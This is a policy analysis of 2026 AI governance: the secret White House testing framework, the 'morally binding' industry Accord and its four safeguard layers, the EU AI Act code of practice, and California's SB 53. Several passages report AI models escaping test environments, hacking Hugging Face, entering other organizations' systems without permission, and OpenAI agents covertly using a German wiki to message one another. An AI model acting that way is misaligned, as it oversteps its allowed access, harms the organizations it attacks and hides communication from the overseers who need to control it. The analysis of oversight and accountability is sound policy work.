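Defenders of the decision cite national security and the likelihood that the framework will change. Secrecy makes some sense for the benchmarks, because developers could train their models to pass a published test without making them any safer. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepted in Mitchell's report that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the program works. The government could safely tell developers whom to contact and how long a review will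 take, for example. The likelihood of changes is also a weak reason for secrecy, since a government can publish a first version and then revise it.

Companies that were not invited are at a disadvantage because they cannot plan a release around a review whose conditions they have not seen. People in the industry told Semafor that these companies may not volunteer for it. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, complained that some competitors had the rules while everyone else had to guess. Even the invited companies have to rely largely on memory because they could not photograph or scan the document, according to Axios. As a result, companies that attended the same meeting could have different understandings of what they agreed to.

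America's allies do not know whether they qualify as trusted partners either. If a government does not, its country's banks and hospitals may have less time to repair their software before a powerful model comes out. When Axios asked about this, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Congress has limited means of judging the arrangement. Gao reported that shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models publicly. But legislators cannot easily copy the framework's good parts or correct its faults without reading it. By contrast, the European car law of 2009 drew on a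 decade of published emissions data from the voluntary period.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request in August that might force the government to release the text. He argued that the agencies' final decisions are public records and that executive privilege does not protect them.

Outsiders cannot check compliance with the framework because it is known only from anonymous descriptions. Wang and colleagues could turn the 2023 commitments into 30 questions because the White House had published the wording. If a company now releases a model without a review, the public cannot tell whether the framework covered that model. The framework therefore ranks below even a press-release promise on the scale of legal force, since critics have no published promise to cite.

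Axios reported in September that the framework contains no process for telling the public about incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In that attack, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13, according to Hugging Face's analysis. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

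Administration officials told companies on August 4 that they would hold a public event about the framework later that month, according to Semafor. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By then, the White House had also reached the Accord, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

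## How was the White House accord of September 2026 made, and what does it require?

Unlike the testing framework, the Accord is public. Trump posted it on his social network, Truth Social, on the evening of September 29, 2026, as one page of text and one of signatures. Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of safeguards: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a committee of the board. According to news reports, the main author was Mark Zuckerberg, who runs one of the companies that signed.

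The accord's title refers to "super intelligence". *AISN #83* explains that this is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Duball gives the document a plainer title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

### From a standards body to a state dinner

Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases entering other organizations' systems without permission, as Mascellino recounts. In July, Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a US-led standards body for AI. Hadas Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then held talks about creating one. By mid-September, Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea.

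Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers and checks whether they follow them. Brokers that deal with the public must generally belong to it, and it can fine or expel those that break its rules. An AI body with the same powers could have enforced its standards, which nobody can do under the Accord. But FINRA's powers rest on federal law. Without a similar law, AI companies could have bound themselves only by contract, and a company that disliked a rule could probably have left.

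A different plan overtook these talks. In the week before the signing, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at Trump's state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Ashley Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, was the first to report that the idea for the Accord came from their conversation. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and sent a draft around before the executives' next meeting with Trump. Huang helped gather support for it.

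At a White House lunch on September 29, Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Later White House statements list SpaceX as the signatory instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon also attended, but neither company signed, though both had accepted the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments.

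Only a few days passed between the dinner and the signatures. By comparison, the agencies had 60 days for the testing framework, and the 2023 commitments may have taken up to eleven weeks.

### Who convened whom?

The Accord was only partly a government-convened agreement. The White House provided the lunch, the president's signature and the publicity, but the proposal seems to have come from a company.

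The evidence for Zuckerberg's role is good, though all of it comes from anonymous sources. Stan (2026) reports in *'This is a start'* that one source gave the story to Ashley Gold's outlet, Semafor, and two others confirmed it. Politico then confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of the five said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment. Some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets, so there could be fewer than eight separate sources. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell which clauses the officials changed.

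The size of the agreed cut depends partly on who makes the first offer. In the earlier invented example of Segerson and Miceli's model, a law requiring a cut of 10 units had a 40% chance of passing, and any agreed cut between 4 and 6.3 units left both sides better off. A regulator who could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer would ask for about 6.3 units, while a firm in the same position would offer just over 4. If the chance of a law fell to 10%, the range would shrink to between 1 and about 3.2 units, and the firm would offer little more than 1.

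The companies had reason to think a federal law was unlikely. On the morning of the lunch, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Duball reported that Johnson told reporters technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas for legislation in an earlier House report, and called consensus "elusive". The model would therefore predict an agreement that required little of the companies, and the Accord looks like one. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of its measures in some form, or had promised them before.

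However, the companies had other reasons to keep the president satisfied. In June the Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models off the market without any new law. Public pressure for tighter guardrails was also growing at the time of the signing, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the standards body by mid-September and was circulating a lighter arrangement about two weeks later, so he may have wanted to prevent the body from being created. But the Accord does not rule out such a body, and all three companies that had discussed one signed the Accord. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could become a first step toward a formal organization. However, the meetings carry no power to impose fines, and the companies did not set a date for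 the first one.

### The four layers

The design resembles how large banks manage risk. The people who run the business have controls, a separate team tests those controls, auditors examine them again, and directors receive the results. Mascellino describes most fully what each layer contains.

| Layer | What the company should do | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run, and what result should stop a release |
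| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal | How independent the team must be, and how quickly the company must act |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what the audit must cover, and whether anyone publishes it |
| Board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Whether the committee can stop a release, and what it must tell the public |

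None of the layers comes with a penalty.

**Internal controls.** Under the first layer, companies monitor what a model can do and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The risks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. As with the testing promise of 2023, the results need not affect a release. A company could find that its model helps novices make a dangerous virus, release the model the next day and still say that it followed this part of the Accord.

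The Seoul commitments, which all six of the Accord's signatories had already accepted, were stronger on this point. They required a company to hold back a model if its risks stayed above the thresholds the company had set. The Accord does not cancel that promise, but a company can now cite the Accord's less demanding one instead.

One clause in the first layer is more demanding because it is a promise about results. Companies should "ensure" that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's models did in July, its developer would have broken this promise however careful its monitoring had been. A victim or a journalist could point to the failure without seeing any internal documents, but only if they knew about the incident. Under the Accord's four layers, reports go only to people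 inside the company or working for it.

The second layer, an internal team, is supposed to catch controls that are documented but not working. For example, staff might have switched off the software that raises an alarm when a model tries to reach the internet, because of false alarms. A team that regularly tests the alarm would notice that it was off.

A team like this can find a problem and still be ignored. Basu recounts that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Accord lets the team report to the board committee as well, so that executives are not the only people who hear a warning. This would work better if team members were also protected from being fired, or if the company had to respond within a fixed time.

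Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, writes in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord's biggest gap concerns the external auditor. She points out that the Accord does not define who can conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work. US law has barred this kind of arrangement in finance since 2002 by prohibiting a public company's auditor from also designing the company's financial information systems.

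An audit's narrow scope can also mislead people. If an auditor examines only a model's defenses against cyber misuse and finds them sound, a customer may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, explain their methods, list what they left out and have their work reviewed by outsiders. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from such requirements, but the gaps she lists are real.

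Even a well-qualified, independent auditor may lack good methods. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them. An audit in January may reveal little about a model that the company releases in April. Desai describes a new commercial service that tries to address this by retesting AI agents every quarter. The Accord does not specify how often an auditor must repeat an audit.

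The fourth layer is a board committee, which receives the findings and can overrule the executives, at least in principle. Its power depends on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace its directors, so a committee there would struggle to block a release he wanted. Directors would have more freedom to object at a company with dispersed shareholders.

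### What does "morally binding" mean?

Trump used the phrase "morally binding" after the lunch, while praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The phrase has no legal meaning. A company that breaks the Accord may lose its customers' trust or the president's goodwill, but nobody can sue it for doing so. Trump also compared the document to a constitution, which is a poor comparison because courts enforce constitutions.

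Trump said he was leaving the policing to companies because AI models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. That is a fair description of the difficulty, but the external auditor the Accord calls for would face it too. Trump added that the authorities would catch people who used the models for harm, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which could act if a company deceived its customers about its safety measures.

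The Accord mentions binding rules in one sentence, quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, which says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. That sentence adds almost nothing to the threat of regulation, because it does not specify which legislator or agency would act, when, or what would make a law necessary. By contrast, the European Commission told carmakers in 1999 that it intended to propose a law if they missed their target or made too little progress.

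The accord may still have some value in a later debate, because six companies have endorsed the view that these four steps could one day belong in law. If Congress took up a bill requiring external audits, any of them would find it awkward to argue that audits were unworkable. They could more easily resist a bill that went beyond the four steps, such as one limiting a model's ability to help with biological weapons, because they have never agreed that such a limit could belong in law.

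### The task force and the dates of December 3

At the signing, Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. In early October he announced an AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

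The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI, according to Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Counted from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027. At its first official meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's council of science and technology advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control of models and accountability for them. The third area overlaps most with the Accord, so the advisers could describe an adequate audit or control.

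The task force and the six signatories met on December 3, about nine weeks after the signing, and agreed on the Accord's first deadlines. The White House published them that evening. Stan lists five promises.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says that it has one |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names an auditor |
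| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the announcement appears, and what dates it contains |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting |

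The roadmap is the easiest promise to check, because the companies have to announce it. It could also be the most informative, since it should show when each company expects its controls to work. But the companies choose their own timelines, so one could announce in December that its controls will be ready in 2029 and still meet the deadline.

Companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor may at first have nothing definite to audit against. A company might then ask its new auditor to help write the standards. That would be practical, but the auditor would later be judging its own work, which is the conflict of interest that worries Desai.

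The description of the external auditor's role changed between September and December. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. In the December statement, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring would be continuous, while one assessment a year could satisfy the September wording. It is unclear from the statement whether the companies meant to change the role.

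The clause on hacking also changed. The Accord concerns models that enter systems in "unintended" ways, but the December statement refers to "unexpected" ones. If a company keeps running a model that its tests show sometimes breaks out of its test environment, the next escape would be unintended but hardly unexpected. Companies that write their internal standards around the later word might therefore leave out dangers they already know about. The change may just be loose drafting, which would become clear if the companies published their standards.

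Besides the audits, several of the Accord's promises still have no date. There is no deadline for companies to fix what the auditors find, and no schedule for the regular meetings on standards. No deadline falls after January 31, 2027, so a company could hire an auditor for one assessment, hold one committee meeting and never repeat either.

### The case for the Accord and against it

The Accord's clearest advantage is speed. Its first deadlines fall about three months after the signing. A federal agency that began an ordinary rulemaking on the same day would probably not have published a proposal by then. The companies agreed quickly partly because they promised little that was new, but they now have a deadline for hiring an outside auditor. Despite her objections, Desai calls the promise of independent assessment encouraging in an industry where companies have mostly judged their own technology.

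The Accord also brought together companies that disagree about how dangerous AI is. Amodei has called for slower development and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed a standards body, but both signed. Huang said that developers were "moving together as one". Common rules can ease the fear that a careful company will lose business to a careless one. Anthropic gave that fear as its reason for dropping its promise to pause alone. The Accord eases it only for the cost of the four layers. It sets no common threshold for delaying a model, so a company that delays one still risks losing customers to the other five signatories and to companies that did not sign.

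Some supporters like the Accord because it is not a law. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it aims to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a path toward a standard for self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls the Accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

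Critics doubt that companies will police themselves well. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, pointed to the recent hacking incidents, whose consequences he expects to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" would reduce the risks. The incidents support the critics, because all three companies that disclosed them had already promised in 2023 to test their models for dangerous behavior. The Accord's outside auditor is meant to address this weakness, but the company chooses the auditor, pays for the work and decides whether the public sees the results.

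How the Accord was drafted adds to the doubts. In 2023 the political economist Victor Menaldo warned that established firms could shape AI rules to suit themselves. The evidence that a company wrote the first draft is much stronger for the Accord than for the 2023 commitments. Company authors know which controls are practical, but they also have a strong incentive to leave out any that would delay a profitable model, and the Accord contains no such control.

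Other supporters see the Accord as groundwork for something stricter. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, proposes internal evaluation by developers, independent assessment by qualified third parties, and government testing for the most serious risks. The Accord has versions of the first two. Microsoft would make pre-release government testing of the most advanced models "mandatory under the rule of law". It advises governments to build on practices the industry has already developed but to keep authority over the requirements.

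The Accord could serve as groundwork for legislation only if legislators learned from it, as European officials learned from the carmakers' emissions figures. But under the Accord, auditors and safety teams report to each company's directors. Unless the companies publish those reports or give them to Congress, legislators will not know which controls failed, how often, or what it cost to fix them.

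## How did the European Union give a negotiated code legal effect?

The European Union started with a law, whereas the Accord's signatories made their promises first and left open whether a law would follow. The EU's AI Act imposed duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Officials then worked with outside experts, companies and campaigners to decide what those duties would mean in practice, and the European Commission published the resulting code of practice for general-purpose AI models on July 10, 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties.

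### What a signature is worth in law

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. Under the Act, all providers of such models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order.

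The law states these duties in a few general sentences, and the code supplies the detail. For example, the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines, including five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

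A code gets its legal effect when the Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, find that it adequately covers the duties in the Act. They published that finding on August 1, 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. Signatories can now show that they comply with the Act by following the code. A company that does not sign has to "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

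Following the code still protects a company less than following a harmonized standard, which gives the company a presumption of conformity that a regulator must overcome. A signatory of the code has only good evidence of compliance, which the Commission weighs case by case. Suppose two companies test their models for hacking ability, one as a harmonized standard requires and the other as the code requires, and both miss the same dangerous flaw. The first could argue that its testing is legally presumed to be sufficient, while the second could argue only that it had done what the Commission considered adequate in general. Under the Act, the code is a stopgap until a standard exists, but when the code took effect the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

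The Commission can also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, through a formal act that a committee of member states must examine. It still described this power in its 2026 guidance on a second code, which covers the marking of AI-generated content. The Act does not specify what general validity would change. On one reading, the code would become the only accepted way to show compliance, so it would in effect be a regulation, binding even companies that had refused to sign. The authorities found the general-purpose code adequate in August 2025 but did not give it general validity.

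Signing also has practical advantages. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and focus on whether they follow the code, while companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information. The Commission may also reduce a fine for a company that has kept its commitments under the code.

The company is therefore choosing between two ways of obeying a law that applies in any case, whereas in Segerson and Miceli's model it compares an agreement with a law that might never pass. As an invented example, suppose that following the code would cost a company 60. Designing its own measures would cost 45, but it sees a 20% chance that the Commission would reject them, and fixing them would cost another 100. The expected cost of using its own measures is 65, so it signs the code. If it thought the chance of rejection was only 10%, the expected cost would be 55 and it would not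 sign.

### Ten months of drafting

The idea of using codes came from governments that wanted less regulation. In November 2023, while legislators were negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy objected to untested rules for developers of foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The final law kept the codes but attached them to binding duties.

*Article 56* of the Act required a code by May 2, 2025, nine months after the law entered into force. If no adequate code was ready by August 2, the Commission could write common rules itself. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore knew when their chance to influence the text would end and who would write the rules if the talks failed, whereas participants in the British copyright talks knew neither.

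| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| July 30, 2024 | The AI Office invites participants and opens a consultation, which draws 427 submissions |
| September 30, 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people attend the opening meeting |
| November 14, 2024 | First draft, 36 pages |
| December 19, 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages |
| March 11, 2025 | Third draft, with 18 commitments, 16 of them for models with systemic risk |
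| May 2, 2025 | The legal deadline passes without a final text |
| July 10, 2025 | Final code, with 12 commitments, 10 of them for models with systemic risk |

Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups and wrote the drafts. The AI Office chose the experts but did not pay them. Most worked at universities or research organizations outside the EU. Participants sent written comments on each draft, often quickly. They had less than three weeks, until March 30, to respond to the third draft, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

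Unlike a negotiated rulemaking committee or a standards body, the experts did not need consensus. They could adopt a rule that most participants disliked, and sometimes did. The companies had influence because they could refuse to sign, and a code that no major developer accepted would have embarrassed the Commission.

Model providers also had better access than anyone else. The AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the experts, while most other participants met the experts only in four large plenary sessions, where few people got to speak. The Act partly supports this difference, since it allows providers to "participate" in drawing up a code and other groups to "support the process". Providers also knew the most about the technology, and only they would have to comply. But their knowledge also helped them argue that a safeguard was impractical, and the other participants were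 not at the workshops to dispute this.

### What changed between the drafts

One of the most disputed provisions was the list of systemic risks that companies should assess. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The third draft required every signatory to assess only four of them: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination to a second list of risks for companies to consider.

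For example, if employers across Europe screened job applicants with a model that systematically ranked older applicants lower, the first draft would have treated this as a systemic risk that the model's developer should examine. Under the third draft, the developer could more easily have decided that the problem was outside its assessment.

There was a reasonable case for the shorter list. The Act ties systemic risk to the special capabilities of the most advanced models, but even a very simple program can discriminate, and other EU laws already prohibit discrimination in employment. However, the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the law protested that a code should not narrow it.

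The final code kept the four compulsory risks but also required signatories to follow a set procedure for identifying others, including risks to fundamental rights. This partly reversed the March change. Comparing the drafts shows how the text changed during the negotiation, but not whose comments led to the changes, because the experts promised not to disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's permission. Still, outsiders know far more about this negotiation than about the drafting of the White House texts.

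The final text is also more specific than the Accord about outside checks. In addition to running its own tests, a provider must have qualified, independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk. This requirement doesn't apply if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the provider looked for suitable evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception could become a large loophole if evaluators remain scarce, but a provider that relies on it must be able to show that it searched.

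### Who signed, and who complained

Twenty-six companies signed the code at first. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A few small firms had joined since 2025, while others, such as Accexible, had disappeared from the list without a public explanation. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

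Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The Act provides for companies without systemic-risk models to skip the safety chapter, which is nearly the opposite of what xAI did, but the Commission accepted xAI's choice. As a result, companies can in practice sign the code's three chapters separately. Meta refused to sign any of them, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

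Some companies that signed had similar complaints. Google warned that the code could slow the release of models in Europe and expose trade secrets. A week before the final version came out, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to suspend major parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral was one of them, yet it signed the code soon afterward. As the invented calculation above would suggest, a company can dislike both options and still choose the less burdensome one.

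Civil society groups complained that the companies had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, criticized the separate workshops in April 2025, and Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the drafts neglected the threat to reliable information. The drop from 16 systemic-risk commitments to 10 is weak evidence for their view, because the drafters merged some commitments and deleted others. The treatment of discrimination is better evidence, because campaigners lost ground on it between November and March, although they or their allies in Parliament recovered some by July.

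### From requests to possible fines

The duties applied from August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish companies for neglecting them. Since August 2, 2026, it can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

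Models that were on the market before August 2025 have another year before the rules become enforceable for them in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Procedural rules for evaluations and fines took effect on August 10, 2026. They cover how a provider must grant access to its model and the provider's right to see the file and answer preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Anthropic had no comparable protection when the US Commerce Department forced its models off the market in June.

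The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

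Wang and colleagues found little public evidence on how companies protected their model weights. A regulator can ask for such information in confidence and penalize a false answer.

The AI Office has already used its formal power in one case. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations, both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office judged the documents insufficient and sent requests that the companies had to answer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

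Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

An investigation would first have to establish that the law covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and its duties for advanced models generally begin once a company puts a model on the market. Both incidents occurred during tests, and OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model it never released. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is stronger for a model the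 company later releases, because testing it is part of preparing it for the market. For a model the company never releases, the exemption seems to favor the company, even if the model escapes and does real damage.

A separate case exposed a gap in the reporting rules. Over two months in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. The company later filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when the report arrived. The Next Web points out that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any of the code's deadlines applied. The code works best for the kinds of incidents its drafters had in mind, which were mostly breaches and injuries.

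The Commission also has few people to do the work. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff members worked on AI safety earlier in 2026, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the nonprofit Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties still rely on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about, for example, test results and the computing power used in training.

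### The disinformation code, 2018 to 2025

The EU had already made one voluntary code part of a legal regime, a process that took nearly seven years. In October 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation after the Commission indicated that it might regulate if the results were unsatisfactory. Their commitments included disclosing who paid for political advertisements and closing fake accounts. Before the signing, a panel of media, academic and consumer representatives complained that the code had no measurable objectives or means of enforcement. The Commission's 2020 review found that companies applied the code unevenly and provided too little data to judge the results.

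A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Large platforms had to report regularly and include figures for individual countries. But each signatory still chose which commitments to accept and could leave without legal penalty. Twitter left in May 2023, about seven months after Elon Musk bought it.

By then the EU had passed the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators accepted the disinformation code as a code of conduct under this law, with effect from July 1. Following the code now helps a large platform show that it is reducing those risks, and independent auditors must check each year whether the platform has kept the commitments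 it accepted. Breaking a commitment can count as evidence that a platform is not managing its risks, though it does not automatically break the law. Fines under the law can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

Companies withdrew promises because the code was about to gain legal force. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos, and that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before the code gained that force. Google could do this because it had promised only the parts of the code it chose. Lawmakers who plan to attach legal consequences to an existing agreement should therefore expect companies to drop some of its content first. The remaining promises are presumably those companies are willing to have audited.

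Twitter, now called X, left the disinformation code but was still bound by the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. These practices breached the Act's own requirements, so the fine does not prove that the code works.

### Why the legal backing held

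Comparing the two codes shows that the decisive feature was a law that imposed duties even on companies that refused to sign. Such a law removes most of the free-rider problem and prevents a company from escaping its duties by withdrawing its signature. The 2022 disinformation code was very detailed, but Twitter could still leave it, so detail alone did not make it enforceable.

Once a law exists, regulators need detailed criteria for judging whether a company complies. Harmonized standards were supposed to provide these for the Act's high-risk rules, which cover uses of AI in areas such as hiring. The standards were late, and legislators postponed the rules, some of them from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for general-purpose models had a finished code and became enforceable on schedule. Other political pressures influenced the postponement, but it would have been much harder to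 justify if the standards had been complete.

The EU has since used the same method for a second code, on marking AI-generated content. That code had more than 180 signatories when the marking rules took effect in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The European route was still slow compared with a negotiation sprint. Almost 23 months passed between the opening meeting on the code and the first formal requests for information, and legislators had spent three years on the Act before that. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the Commission could request access to the model but not require it. Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that complying with such requests would become mandatory in August.

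## How have voluntary promises become enforceable in the United States?

Voluntary promises in the United States have become enforceable mainly through state laws, first in California and from January 2027 in New York. The country has no federal law like the AI Act that could give a code legal force, and Congress has debated several bills but passed none. Federal regulators can also treat a broken promise as deception, and agencies can write promises into contracts, but neither route is publicly known to have led to a penalty for breaking an AI safety pledge.

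### California turns the safety framework into a duty

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. He then convened a group of experts to work out a different approach, according to *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country.

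The California Legislature based *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on AI companies' own promises. In the bill's opening findings, it acknowledged that the major developers had already made frontier safety frameworks an industry best practice. But it added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and concluded that reporting has to be mandatory.

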